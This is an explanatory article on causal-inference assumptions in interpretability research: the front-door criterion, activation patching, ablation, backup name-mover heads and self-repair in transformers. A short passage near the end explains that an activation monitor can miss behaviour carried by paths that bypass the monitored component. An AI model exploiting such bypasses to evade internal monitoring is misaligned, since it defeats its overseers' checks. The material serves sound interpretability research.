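# How often causal graph assumptions about neural network internals survive empirical checking

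## What are complete mediation and an unconfounded mediator?

A mediator is a variable through which a cause acts on an outcome. If smoking leaves tar in the lungs and the tar causes cancer, then tar mediates the effect of smoking on cancer. Researchers who study neural network internals reason similarly that a change in the input changes some internal quantity, which in turn changes the output. This reasoning often relies on two assumptions. Complete mediation is the assumption that every causal path from the input to the output passes through the chosen mediator. An unconfounded mediator is one that shares no uncontrolled common cause with the input or the output. Both assumptions come from causal inference, the part of statistics that studies the effects of interventions.

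### Causal graphs and the do-operator

A causal graph is a set of variables connected by arrows that never form a loop. An arrow from X to Y means that changing X can change Y directly, without going through any other variable in the graph. *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) treats each variable as a function of the variables whose arrows point at it and a random disturbance, with all disturbances independent of one another. An intervention replaces one variable's function with a constant and leaves the other functions unchanged. Pearl wrote this operation as set(x), but the usual notation now is do(x). P(y | do(x)) is the distribution of Y when an intervention sets X to x, while P(y | x) is the distribution of Y among the cases in which X happened to equal x.

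Ride-hailing illustrates how much P(y | x) and P(y | do(x)) can differ. In Chicago in 2019, Uber and Lyft passengers could authorise a shared ride in return for a lower fare, and an algorithm then determined whether another passenger joined them. *The Paper of How* (Bellemare, Bloem and Wexler, 2024) examined 95.7 million of that year's rides. Passengers who authorised sharing tipped on 8.7 percent of rides, and those who declined tipped on 20.4 percent. These rates are values of P(y | x). They may be a poor guide to P(y | do(x)), the tipping rate if the app authorised sharing by coin toss, because thrifty people are more likely to choose the cheaper option and less likely to tip. Thrift is a confounder, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome, and the ride data contain no measure of it. Whether a second passenger joined is a mediator.

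Most of the assumptions in a causal graph are in the arrows it leaves out. For example, leaving out the arrow from authorising a shared ride to tipping means assuming that authorising affects the tip only if somebody actually shares the ride. Pearl was explicit that his method starts from such assumptions and does not check them. It determines whether a given set of assumptions is enough to compute an effect from data in which nobody intervened.

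### The front-door criterion

One set of claims that is enough goes by the name of the front-door criterion. It covers the awkward case in which an unobserved variable U causes both X and Y, so that no adjustment for measured background variables can help. A back-door path is a chain of arrows, in whatever direction, that begins with an arrow pointing into the first variable; a common cause creates one. A mediator M satisfies the criterion for the effect of X on Y when three conditions hold:

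1. M intercepts every directed path from X to Y.
2. No open back-door path connects X and M.
3. X blocks every back-door path between M and Y.

Condition 1 is complete mediation. Conditions 2 and 3 together mean that the mediator is unconfounded. M can also be a set of variables, as in the criterion stated in *Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures with Unobserved Confounding* (2026). This is useful for networks, where a mediator is usually a vector of many numbers.

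Given the three conditions, the effect of X on Y follows from observed quantities in three steps. Because nothing confounds X and M, the effect of X on M equals the association between them: P(m | do(x)) = P(m | x). The effect of M on Y takes more care, since M and Y are also connected backwards through X and U. Holding X fixed closes that route. An analyst therefore compares outcomes across values of M inside each group x′ and averages over the groups according to their size, which gives P(y | do(m)) = Σₓ′ P(y | x′, m) P(x′). Complete mediation supplies the last step. If X reaches Y only through M, then forcing X to x does to Y exactly what it does by way of M, so the two effects chain together:

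P(y | do(x)) = Σₘ P(m | x) Σₓ′ P(y | x′, m) P(x′)

The intervention sets the value x, while x′ stands for the values people had without the intervention, which are included only to adjust for the confounder.

The formula also needs positivity, which means that every combination of values it uses can occur in the data. The ride data don't meet this requirement, because passengers who declined sharing never shared a ride, so there are no data on how they would have tipped if they had. Bellemare and colleagues therefore estimate the effect only for passengers who authorised sharing.

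When all the relations are linear, the formula reduces to the product of two regression coefficients, the slope from regressing M on X and the coefficient on M from regressing Y on both M and X. In the ride data, authorising raised the chance of actually sharing by 0.677, and sharing lowered the chance of a tip by 1.15 percentage points with authorisation held fixed. The estimated effect is therefore a drop of 0.78 points. A plain regression with the same controls gave a drop of 6.28 points, about eight times as large.

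The other 5.5 points are in the coefficient on authorisation itself, which the front-door method discards on the ground that it reflects the sort of person who authorises sharing. Only complete mediation justifies this. If passengers who pick the budget option came to think of the trip as a budget trip, and tipped less even when they rode alone, part of the 5.5 points would be a real effect of authorising, but the regression output would look exactly the same. Bellemare and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that riders see the fare before they choose, and that the analysis controls for that fare and compares rides between the same districts in the same two-hour slot. This defence is reasonable, but it depends on knowledge of ride-hailing, and no further regression on these variables could replace it.

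Pearl's own example of smoking, tar and cancer is less convincing. He stipulated that smoking must affect cancer only through tar. Critics cited by Bellemare and colleagues reply that smoking may well affect cancer in other ways, which would violate complete mediation, and that a hazardous workplace could cause both tar deposits and cancer, which would confound the mediator.

### A linear example with numbers

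A small made-up system shows what each failure does to the estimate. Let U be a hidden common cause of X and Y, and let every disturbance e, like U itself, be independent and normal with variance 1:

X = U + e₁

M = aX + e₂

Y = bM + cX + U + e₃

The coefficient c measures the effect of any bypass, a route from X to Y that avoids M. If a = 0.8, b = 0.5 and c = 0.3, one more unit of X raises Y by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 through M and by 0.30 around it, so the true effect is 0.70.

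Regressing M on X gives a coefficient of 0.8. Regressing Y on M and X gives 0.5 for M, which is correct because, with X held fixed, M varies only through e₂, which is independent of U. The front-door estimate is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. It omits the 0.30 from the bypass, which the second regression includes in the coefficient on X. That coefficient is 0.80, with the other 0.50 coming from the confounder U, and the front-door method discards all of it.

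A statistician who sees only X, M and Y cannot detect this mistake, even with more data, because a different system produces exactly the same joint distribution of the three variables. In that system, there is no bypass (c = 0), U acts on Y with strength 1.6 instead of 1, and the disturbance e₃ has variance 0.22. Its true effect is 0.40, so the front-door estimate is correct for that system but not for the original.

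In the system with the bypass, 0.40 is still the indirect effect of X, the part that travels through the mediator, but it is no longer the whole effect. Ghassami, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference with Hidden Mediators*, write complete mediation as an equation between potential outcomes. In the notation used here it is Y(x, m) = Y(m), which means that once the mediator is fixed at m, the value of x makes no further difference. They then drop this requirement and note that the same formula still identifies the indirect effect under a suitably strengthened no-confounding assumption.

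Now suppose c is 0 again, and a new hidden variable W, also with variance 1, adds one unit to both M and Y for each unit increase in W. The true effect of X on Y is 0.40. The regression of M on X still gives 0.8, since W is unrelated to X. But with X fixed, W and e₂ contribute equally to the variation in M, so a one-unit increase in M goes with an average increase of half a unit in W, which raises Y directly by another half unit. The estimated coefficient on M is therefore 1.0 instead of the true 0.5, and the front-door estimate doubles to 0.80.

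| System | True effect of X on Y | Y regressed on X alone | Front-door estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both assumptions hold | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Bypass of 0.3 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| Hidden common cause of M and Y | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

With a bypass, the estimate omits the effect that goes through the bypass. It is too low here only because that effect has the same sign as the mediated effect. If c were −0.3, the true total effect would be 0.10 and the estimate would be four times that. With a confounded mediator, the estimate attributes to M an effect that W produces.

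Simulations by Bellemare and colleagues show the same two patterns. When two parallel mediators each carried half of a total effect of 0.500 and one was left out of the analysis, the front-door estimate was 0.246. When the two mediators were in series on a single path, using either one alone recovered the full effect, so whether a mediator is complete depends on how the paths run, not on how many mediators there are. Another simulation let the confounder of X and Y also affect M, with increasing strength. The front-door estimate was closer to the truth than plain regression when this effect was weak, equally bad at a coefficient of about 1, and worse above that.

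### The transformer as a causal graph

A language model takes in text and returns a score, called a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A higher logit means a higher probability. Most language models are transformers. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of articles about how transformers compute, describes the architecture as an embedding that turns tokens into vectors, then a series of blocks, then an unembedding that turns vectors into logits. Each block has an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron), an ordinary small neural network.

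The residual stream connects the blocks. It holds one vector for each token position, and each layer takes these vectors as input and adds its output to them. An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, and their outputs are summed. Heads are the only parts that move information between token positions, since the MLP processes each position separately. After the final block, the model computes the logits for the next token from the vector at the last position.

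This architecture translates directly into a causal graph. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) takes the attention heads and MLPs as nodes, adds input nodes for the token embeddings and an output node for the logits, and draws the residual connections as arrows. The model's code specifies these arrows, so researchers don't have to guess at them as they do with tar and cancer. There are many of them because each component feeds every later layer through the running sum, which also carries earlier contributions past any single component. Researchers therefore look for a circuit, a subset of the components and connections that is supposed to carry out a particular task.

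The indirect-object task is a standard test case for this kind of work. Shi and colleagues give the example "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to". The next word should be "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. The score, called the logit difference, is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", so it is positive when the model gives the correct name the higher logit.

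Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the task in *Interpretability in the Wild*, using GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the mean logit difference was 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3 percent of the time. That difference makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model gave the right name an average probability of only 49 percent because many other words, such as "the", can follow "to", while the logit difference compares only the two names.

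Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads for the task. Some heads respond to the repetition at the second "John". Others use that signal to reduce later heads' attention to the repeated name. These later heads, called name movers, attend mostly to "Mary" from the last position and copy it to the output. In the earlier sections' terms, the arrangement of names in the sentence is X, the logit difference is Y, and the output of a name mover at the last position is a candidate for M.

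### Ablation and activation patching

To find out whether a component matters, researchers replace its activation (the numbers it outputs on a given input) with another value and run the rest of the model as usual. This is an intervention in Pearl's sense because it replaces one function with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. When the aim is to remove the component's contribution, the procedure is called ablation. Versions of ablation differ in the replacement value.

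Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros, but zero has no special status inside a network. If a head's output stays near some average on every input, later components may depend on that average as a constant, and zeroing the head removes the constant along with the information. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes information that varies across the set and keeps what is constant, so the choice of set determines what the ablation tests. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences built from the same templates but with three unrelated names, like "When Alice and Bob went for a walk, Carol gave an apple to". These sentences preserve the grammar but have no single correct completion. Averaging over the original sentences would have kept too much information,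 such as the fact that a name occurs twice. They also averaged within each template, so that a given position always held the same part of speech.

Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with the one it had on a different input. The argument for it is that an average can be a value the network never produces. For example, a component that outputs +1 and −1 equally often has a mean of 0, but later layers may never have received a 0 from it. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) prefers values from another input, citing the argument that zeros and means both push the model too far from possible activations.

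Resample ablation is one direction of a more general technique, activation patching, which copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another and measures the change in the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. In the running example, the experimenter pairs the clean sentence about Mary and John with a corrupted sentence that differs in one respect, such as "When Mary and John went for a walk, Mary gave an apple to", for which the right answer is "John". The experimenter runs the model on the corrupted sentence and saves its activations, then runs it on the clean sentence but overwrites the activation at one chosen component with the saved one. They compare the resulting logit difference with its value in the unpatched clean run, and repeat the process for the other components of interest.

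Copying corrupted activations into the clean run, as here, is called noising. It tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising copies clean activations into the corrupted run and tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two are not symmetric. For example, suppose a component C produces the right answer only if A and B both supply the right signal. Noising A alone breaks the behaviour, so A looks important, but denoising A alone restores nothing because B is still wrong, so A looks unimportant. If C needs only one of A and B, noising A does nothing while B still works, and denoising A fully restores the behaviour. This second case occurs in real models with backup heads, which increase their contribution when the usual heads fail.

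In denoising, the patched activation comes from a run on the clean sentence, so restoring it also restores what earlier components contributed to it. A successful result therefore doesn't show that the whole computation happens at the patched component.

The choice of corrupted sentence affects what a patch can detect. The pair above changes both the name missing from the second clause and that name's position in the sentence. If the corrupted sentence is instead "When John and Mary went for a walk, Mary gave an apple to", the missing name is again the first one mentioned, so the comparison traces the name's identity and not its position. Some earlier work made the corrupted run by adding random noise to the embeddings of key words. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compares that method with swapping in other words. One advantage of swapping is that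 the corrupted sentence is a normal sentence with its own natural answer, which is an obvious second term for the logit difference.

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference more than other scores. Components add vectors to the residual stream, and the logit difference is a nearly linear function of the final sum, so a component that adds one unit usually adds one unit whatever the others do. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. The logit difference is also useful for testing how the model chooses between two names, because a head that favours names in general raises "Mary" and "John" alike and leaves the difference unchanged. However, the score can mislead when a patch merely damages the model. In a corrupted run the model strongly favours the wrong name, and the damage will lower that name's logit.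 The logit difference then rises as if the patch had restored something, so it is worth checking the two logits separately as well.

### From one activation to a mechanism

Activation patching estimates a quantity from causal mediation analysis, the natural indirect effect, as Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, set out. Write Y(clean, M corrupted) for the logit difference on the clean sentence with one activation taken from the corrupted run. Noising then measures

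Y(clean, M clean) − Y(clean, M corrupted)

while the total effect of changing the sentence is Y(clean) − Y(corrupted). Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit difference is 3.5 on the clean sentence and −3.5 on the corrupted one, and that patching a single name mover lowers it from 3.5 to 2.1. The total effect is 7.0 and the patch accounts for 1.4 of it. Had that head's output mediated the effect completely, patching it alone would have taken the score all the way to −3.5.

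A researcher with a network is better placed than an economist with ride records. She can run the model on both sentences and subtract to get the total effect, so she doesn't need the front-door formula. She can also set an activation to any value. But she usually wants to explain how the model gets from the names in the sentence to the answer, and she has only a measurement at one head or one layer. Complete mediation and an unconfounded mediator support different parts of the inference from that measurement to the explanation.

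Under complete mediation, every path from the sentence to the answer runs through M, so she can treat the effect through M as the whole effect. A monitor on M will detect anything about the names that affects the answer, and someone who overwrites M controls the names' entire effect on it. If some path bypasses M, her measurement at M may be accurate but miss part of the effect, as happened to the analyst who reported the effect of X as 0.40 when it was 0.70.

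If the mediator M is unconfounded, a researcher can estimate its effect on the output from correlations alone. She can record activations while the model processes ordinary text and relate them to the outputs, without overwriting anything. But if an earlier head affects both M and the output, M will correlate with the logit difference partly because of that head. She could then estimate M's influence as 1.0 from a regression when overwriting M would have shown 0.5.

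## Which assumptions does a transformer's design guarantee?

A transformer's design guarantees complete mediation only for the whole residual stream at a single layer, across every token position. Whether anything smaller is a complete mediator depends on the trained weights, so researchers have to test it. The design also settles whether there is confounding, but this does little to help researchers avoid interventions.

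### The whole residual stream at one layer

Write r for the residual stream after some layer, with one vector for each token position. The next layer computes its output from r and nothing else, the layer after that works from the updated stream, and so on up to the logits. Everything after the chosen layer is therefore a fixed function G:

logits = G(r)

If an experimenter overwrites r with a value m, the logits become G(m), regardless of the input sentence. Ghassami and colleagues define complete mediation by this same equation, Y(x, m) = Y(m), and it holds at every layer.

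In the running example, copying the whole stream at layer 6 from the corrupted run into the clean run takes the logit difference from 3.5 to exactly −3.5. Copying it at layer 2 or layer 11 would also reproduce the corrupted run's output, even in a network with random weights, because the transformer's design guarantees this whatever the weights are. The experiment is a good check on the patching code, but it doesn't show how the model chooses between two names. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) nevertheless reports a result of this kind as a finding about steering.

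The guarantee applies only to a single forward pass. A model runs once for each new token it writes, and in every run the early layers can use their own activations for the prompt. Overwriting layer 6 while the model processes the prompt therefore doesn't stop the prompt from affecting later words through layers 1 to 5.

Sometimes it is enough to patch only some of the positions. In GPT-2 and similar models, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The clean and corrupted sentences first differ at the name that opens the second clause, so all vectors before that name are identical in the two runs. Patching from that name onwards therefore has the same effect as patching every position.

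Full-layer mediation is more useful for bookkeeping. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studies whether a model can report a concept that researchers have injected into its activations. It defines a complete cut as a set of variables that intercepts every path from the cause to the output, with no variable in the set downstream of another. For a small change in the injection strength s, the effect on an output score L is then a sum over the variables Aᵢ in the cut:

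dL/ds = Σᵢ (∂L/∂Aᵢ) × (∂Aᵢ/∂s)

Each term is the injection's effect on one variable multiplied by that variable's effect on the output. The terms must add up to the total effect, so a researcher who has explained some of them knows how much remains. If the set were incomplete, she would not know whether the missing part was small.

### Why every smaller mediator has a bypass

The residual stream is a running sum, so a component adds to it without replacing what was there. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows that every transformer has a direct path on which a token's embedding reaches the logits without passing through any layer. That path can only relate the current token to the next one, as when "Obama" follows "Barack". In a model with one attention layer and no MLPs, the logits are the sum of the direct path's term and one term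 for each head, so the other terms bypass any given head.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues list the paths around each component in a full transformer. Information can bypass an attention head through the other heads in its layer or through the skip connection, which carries the incoming stream forward unchanged. It can bypass an MLP only through the skip connection. Some models, such as Pythia, run attention and the MLP in parallel, so information can also bypass a head through the MLP.

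| Candidate mediator | What can carry information around it |
|---|---|
| Residual stream at one layer, all positions | Nothing |
| Residual stream at one position | Other positions, which later heads can read |
| One attention head | The skip connection and the other heads in its layer |
| One MLP | The skip connection |
| One direction in the residual stream | All the other directions |
| Sparse features at one layer | Whatever the features fail to reconstruct |

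In GPT-2 small, a path can cross each attention layer through any of 12 heads or the skip connection, then cross the MLP layer through the MLP or its skip connection. That makes 26 paths through each block and 26¹², or about 10¹⁷, through all twelve, even ignoring token positions. Each head lies on one thirteenth of them. This count doesn't measure how much each path carries, and most may carry next to nothing. In terms of the earlier linear example, the architecture includes the arrow from X to Y that bypasses M, but training sets its strength c, which could be zero.

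Experiments have found some small mediators that work well and some that do not, and *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports one of each. In controlled tasks where a model tracked a state through a series of moves, the experimenters overwrote a component of the residual stream at a single token so that it encoded a different state. The model then applied the next move to the substituted state. Overwriting one dimension was enough for the full effect in one task, and two dimensions were enough in another.

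The same paper also tested function vectors, which make a model perform a task when added to the residual stream. The experimenters took the exact final-token vector from a matched prompt that set the task correctly and copied it once into another run, but this had almost no effect. Later heads could still attend to the original prompt at every other position, so the final position was far from a complete mediator. The test covered only one task and one layer per model, but one failure is enough to show that the design does not guarantee that a single position is a complete mediator.

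A direction can fail in the same way even if researchers choose it for its predictive value. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found the direction that best predicted how often Google's Gemma 3 27B would detect an injected concept. Swapping the concepts' components along that direction lowered the detection rate for easily detected concepts from 65.3 to 49.6 percent. Swapping everything except that direction lowered it to 31.6 percent. The direction carried part of the effect, but the components outside it carried more.

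A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates each residual vector as a sum of a few learned directions, called features, and leaves a reconstruction error. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* counts the features at one layer as a complete cut only if the errors are included and all positions are covered. A causal graph that shows the features but omits the errors leaves out the paths that run through those errors.

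### Confounding in a network without noise

In the linear example, an analyst could learn the effect of M from observation because the disturbance e₂ still moved M when X was fixed. A trained language model has no such disturbance. Its weights are frozen, and it samples the next word only after computing the logits, so the same text always produces the same activations, apart from rounding error.

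If X is the entire text, both of the front-door criterion's conditions on confounding hold automatically. Nothing can confound X and M because M depends only on X. An earlier head may well affect both M and the output, but it is also a function of the text, so holding the text fixed holds the head fixed.

Holding the text fixed also fixes the activation M. Positivity therefore fails, because given the text, one activation value has probability 1 and every other value has probability 0. The front-door formula requires the output for each activation m combined with every text x′, and almost none of these combinations occur when the model runs normally.

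If we remove e₂ from the linear system with the bypass of 0.3, M is exactly 0.8X, so no regression can separate the effects of M and X. The slope of Y on X alone is still 1.20, and any pair of coefficients fits the data equally well if 0.8 times the coefficient on M plus the coefficient on X equals 1.20. For example, the coefficient on M could be 0.5, 0 or 1.5, giving front-door estimates of 0.40, 0 and 1.20 respectively.

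A researcher might restore some variation by defining X as one feature of the text, such as which name occurs twice, and letting the other words vary. M then varies at fixed X, but all of that variation comes from the rest of the text, which also feeds the bypass and is therefore a hidden common cause of M and Y, like W in the earlier example. With e₂ gone, the estimated coefficient on M in that example rises from 1.0 to 1.5, and the front-door estimate of the whole effect is 1.20, three times the true 0.40. To avoid this, the researcher would need a feature of the text that affects M and has no other route to the output, and nothing in the architecture provides one.

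An experimenter can produce the missing combinations by intervening, which means running the model on x′, overwriting M with m and reading off the output. But training exposed the later layers only to combinations that occur naturally, so their response to others may be unlike anything the model does in ordinary use.

Software can overwrite an activation because it can change the activation without changing the text. This isn't possible when the mediator is itself a property of the text. In *Beyond Surface Structure*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2024) wanted to separate the effect of a question's meaning on a model's answer from the effect of its wording. Their calculation needs a question that keeps its original meaning but has the wording it would have had if the meaning had changed. For "What is 50 times 20?", the changed version hides the 50, and no question can hide the number and still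 ask the same thing. Han and colleagues therefore substitute a question that hides a less important word. They also state that positivity holds, which is hard to accept for a combination of meaning and wording that no text could have.

### The recanting witness

A researcher who patches a head usually wants to measure the effect along one path. In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) worked out when experiments can recover such an effect. In their example, the AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, for which patients take painkillers. Everything except the headaches affects survival directly.

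Suppose someone asks how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. AZT affects pneumonia, which affects survival both directly and through antibiotics. The effect in question includes the direct path from pneumonia to survival but excludes the path through antibiotics. Calculating it requires pneumonia to be as it would be with AZT on the first path and as it would be without AZT on the second. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness. Blocking the path through painkillers raises no such difficulty, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

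A variable R is a recanting witness if the analyst keeps a path from X through R to Y and blocks another path from R to Y. Avin and colleagues proved that no collection of ordinary experiments can determine the effect along the kept paths when there is a recanting witness. Experiments can determine this effect if there are no recanting witnesses and no hidden common causes.

Their proof compares two systems, which can be pictured as two populations, each with three equally common types of patient. In the first population, one type has a symptom only with a drug, and the other two have it only without the drug. In the second, one type always has the symptom, one has it only without the drug, and one never has it. In both populations, a third of patients have the symptom with the drug and two thirds have it without, so trials give the same results. But the drug changes the condition of every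 patient in the first population and only a third of patients in the second. A path-specific effect with a recanting witness depends on this difference, which a trial can't detect if it observes each patient under only one treatment.

In a transformer, the residual stream just before a head is a recanting witness for that head, because it feeds both the head and the skip connection. Isolating the path through a name mover means giving the head the stream from the clean sentence while the skip connection carries the stream from the corrupted one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that skip connections cause this problem for every component. Linear models don't have this problem, according to Avin and colleagues, because the effect of a path is a product of coefficients, whatever the other paths carry. The residual stream is a sum, but the attention layers and MLPs that read it are not linear.

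The proof depends on background variables that nobody can observe or hold fixed. In a network with frozen weights, the only background variable is the input text, which the researcher supplies. She can therefore run the same text with and without an intervention and compare the results.

### Cross-world independence

Epidemiologists can't do that, so they often assume cross-world independence, which means that Y(x, m), the outcome under one treatment with the mediator set to m, is independent of M(x′), the mediator's value under a different treatment. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) explains that nobody can verify this even in principle, since no person receives both treatments at once. Even a measured recanting witness violates the assumption.

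The cross-world independence assumption can also fail when neither treatment group shows confounding. Andrews and Didelez imagine a study of whether knee replacement improves quality of life by increasing walking speed. Suppose a gene slows people who keep their own knee and worsens scarring in people who have the operation. Without surgery, the gene affects quality of life only through walking speed. With surgery, it doesn't affect walking speed. Neither group therefore shows confounding of speed and quality of life, but the gene still links a person's speed without surgery to her quality of life with it, and mediation analysis assumes those two are independent.

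Without the cross-world independence assumption, data usually narrow the effect only to a range. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) compares such ranges, including those for cases where only this assumption fails. Determining the effect exactly would require what Andrews and Didelez, following Robins and Greenland, call a "crossover trial without carryover effects", in which a person receives one treatment, returns exactly to their earlier state, and then receives the other.

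A network can be rerun on the same sentences under different interventions, because one run doesn't affect the next. There are four outcomes to compute: each sentence, clean or corrupted, run with its own activation at M and with the other's. All four are ordinary forward passes, so for a given pair of sentences the effect through M can be calculated exactly, rather than only bounded, without assuming cross-world independence. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that denoising recovers exactly the effect along the paths through M, with the bypass held at its corrupted value. Noising measures the effect of M with the bypass at its clean value, so the two can disagree when the effect of M depends on the bypass's value.

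The assumption is needed again if an experimenter breaks up the pairs by patching in activations from randomly chosen sentences instead of each sentence's own corrupted version. On average this gives the same answer only if Y(clean, m) is independent of M(corrupted) across sentences. Name movers are an obvious exception. Patching a name mover from the matched corrupted sentence should remove support for "Mary" and add support for "John". Patching it from a sentence about Alice and Bob might bring in "Bob" instead, which only removes support for "Mary". Here, at least, the experimenter can test the assumption by running both versions and comparing the results.

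### Do researchers who can intervene need these assumptions?

A researcher who can overwrite any activation doesn't need the front-door formula, and no confounder is hidden from her. One could reasonably ask why the formula's conditions should matter to her.

A researcher can make many claims about a transformer without checking the assumptions of a causal graph. If she reports that replacing one head's activation lowered the logit difference by 1.4 on a pair of sentences, her statement is true whether or not the head is a complete mediator. Similarly, an engineer who has counted refusals can claim that adding a certain vector makes a model refuse more requests without relying on those assumptions.

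*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* found that a function vector steered the model at full strength but lost its effect when scaled down to the size of the change that occurs naturally between prompts. The successful steering therefore showed that the vector could produce the behaviour, but it was poor evidence that the model ordinarily produces the behaviour that way.

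The ability to intervene doesn't guarantee complete mediation either, but it does let us test for it, which was never possible with the ride-hailing data. If mediation is complete, noising M and denoising M must each reproduce the total effect. The invented name-mover patch failed the noising test. A mediator that passed both tests would be complete for that pair of sentences, but other sentences could still use the bypass, so a general claim needs a varied set of pairs.

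A transformer's design helps monitoring the least. A monitor that reads M while a model serves users overwrites nothing and has no corrupted version of a request to compare with the original, so it still depends on complete mediation. If M predicts the behaviour only because the rest of the text causes both, the prediction may fail when users start writing a different kind of text.

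## Do other components take over when one is removed?

Consider a toy network with two components, M and B, each of which can be on (1) or off (0):

output = M + (1 − M)B

On ordinary inputs, M and B are both on and the output is 1. M supplies all of it, because the backup term (1 − M)B is 0 while M is on. Removing M raises the backup term to 1, so the output stays at 1. Removing only B also leaves the output at 1. Removing both reduces it to 0, but an experimenter who ablated one component at a time would conclude that neither matters.

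Only M affects the output of this network on ordinary inputs, but it isn't a complete mediator. If the experimenter holds M at 0, the input can still turn B on or off, and the output changes with B.

### The indirect-object circuit and its backup heads

Wang and colleagues found a similar arrangement in GPT-2 small when they traced the circuit for the indirect-object task. They worked backwards from the logits using path patching, a form of activation patching that replaces a head's output only along chosen paths. If the chosen path runs straight to the logits, later heads still receive the original value, so the experiment isolates the head's direct effect on the answer.

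Replacing the outputs of three heads, called name movers, sharply lowered the logit difference. On average, these heads placed 59 percent of their attention on the correct name. To check whether they copy whatever name they attend to, the researchers passed the vectors of name tokens through each head's weights. The same name came out among the top five tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. Two other heads, called negative name movers, lowered the logit of the name they attended to. The researchers then used the same replacement method to trace the rest of the circuit backwards from the name movers.

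Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once to check that they hadn't missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent. They repeated the path patching in the damaged model, found other heads now writing the answer, and called the eight with the most direct influence "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of the eight behaved much like name movers, two attended to both names equally and copied both, and two mostly copied the repeated name. Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup heads arose from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages redundancy.

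The averages that replaced the name movers' outputs carry no information about who should receive the apple, yet the model still scored "Mary" higher by nearly the usual margin. The information must have reached the logits by another route, so the three name movers together are far from a complete mediator.

Backup heads also make it hard to know when a circuit is complete. With everything outside the circuit knocked out, the 26 heads retained 87 percent of the logit difference, but a simpler circuit without any backup heads matched the full model about as well. Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test, which checks whether the circuit and the full model still agree after the same heads are removed from both. They agreed when the researchers removed random heads or a whole class of heads. However, a search for the worst case showed that the circuit still leaves out something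 that matters when certain sets of heads are removed. Removing these sets produced a gap of as much as 3.09 between the circuit's logit difference and the full model's, which is nearly as large as the original logit difference of 3.56.

### Self-repair beyond GPT-2 small

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested whole layers of Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer Google DeepMind model trained without dropout, on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured the direct effect, which is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer, and the total effect, which is how far that logit falls after resample ablation of the layer. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should be at least as large because ablation also deprives later layers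 of whatever they would have used from that layer.

Two changes in later layers partly compensated for the loss. A later attention layer increased its support for the answer, which McGrath and colleagues called the Hydra effect. Late MLPs, which lower the preferred answer's logit in the intact model, also lowered it less. Together these changes restored about 70 percent of the lost logit at the middle layers, where they were strongest. In a regression at layer 23, the lost direct effect explained 92 percent of the variance in compensation, and nearly all of that compensation came from the MLPs. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation for self-repair.

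Erasure and self-repair have opposite implications for complete mediation, as a toy model from the same paper shows. Let a component x normally equal the input u, and let the output be y = x + f. Under erasure, f = −x. Under self-repair in the strict sense, f = 0 when x = u, and f = u otherwise. In both cases, ablating x leaves y unchanged. But the erasing component reads only x, so the input affects y only through x and complete mediation holds. The self-repairing component can get u only along a path that bypasses x, so complete mediation fails.

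Partial erasure is the more realistic case. If f = −0.7x, then y = 0.3x, so the direct effect of x is more than three times its total effect even though x is a complete mediator. An experimenter who expected the two effects to match would see 70 percent "repair" when nothing had bypassed x. The layer 23 result is therefore weak evidence against complete mediation. The attention layers are better evidence, because a layer that adds support for "baseball" after the ablation must be getting "baseball" from somewhere else.

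Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied ordinary text instead of factual prompts, and single heads instead of layers. They ablated each head of Pythia-1B over a million tokens of the model's training data and ran similar tests on other models. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the correct token's logit by only 0.2, the repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some repair, but it was partial and very uneven. Repair for the same head ranged from negligible on some tokens to more than the head's original contribution on others, where ablating the head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda doubted that any single mechanism would explain this.

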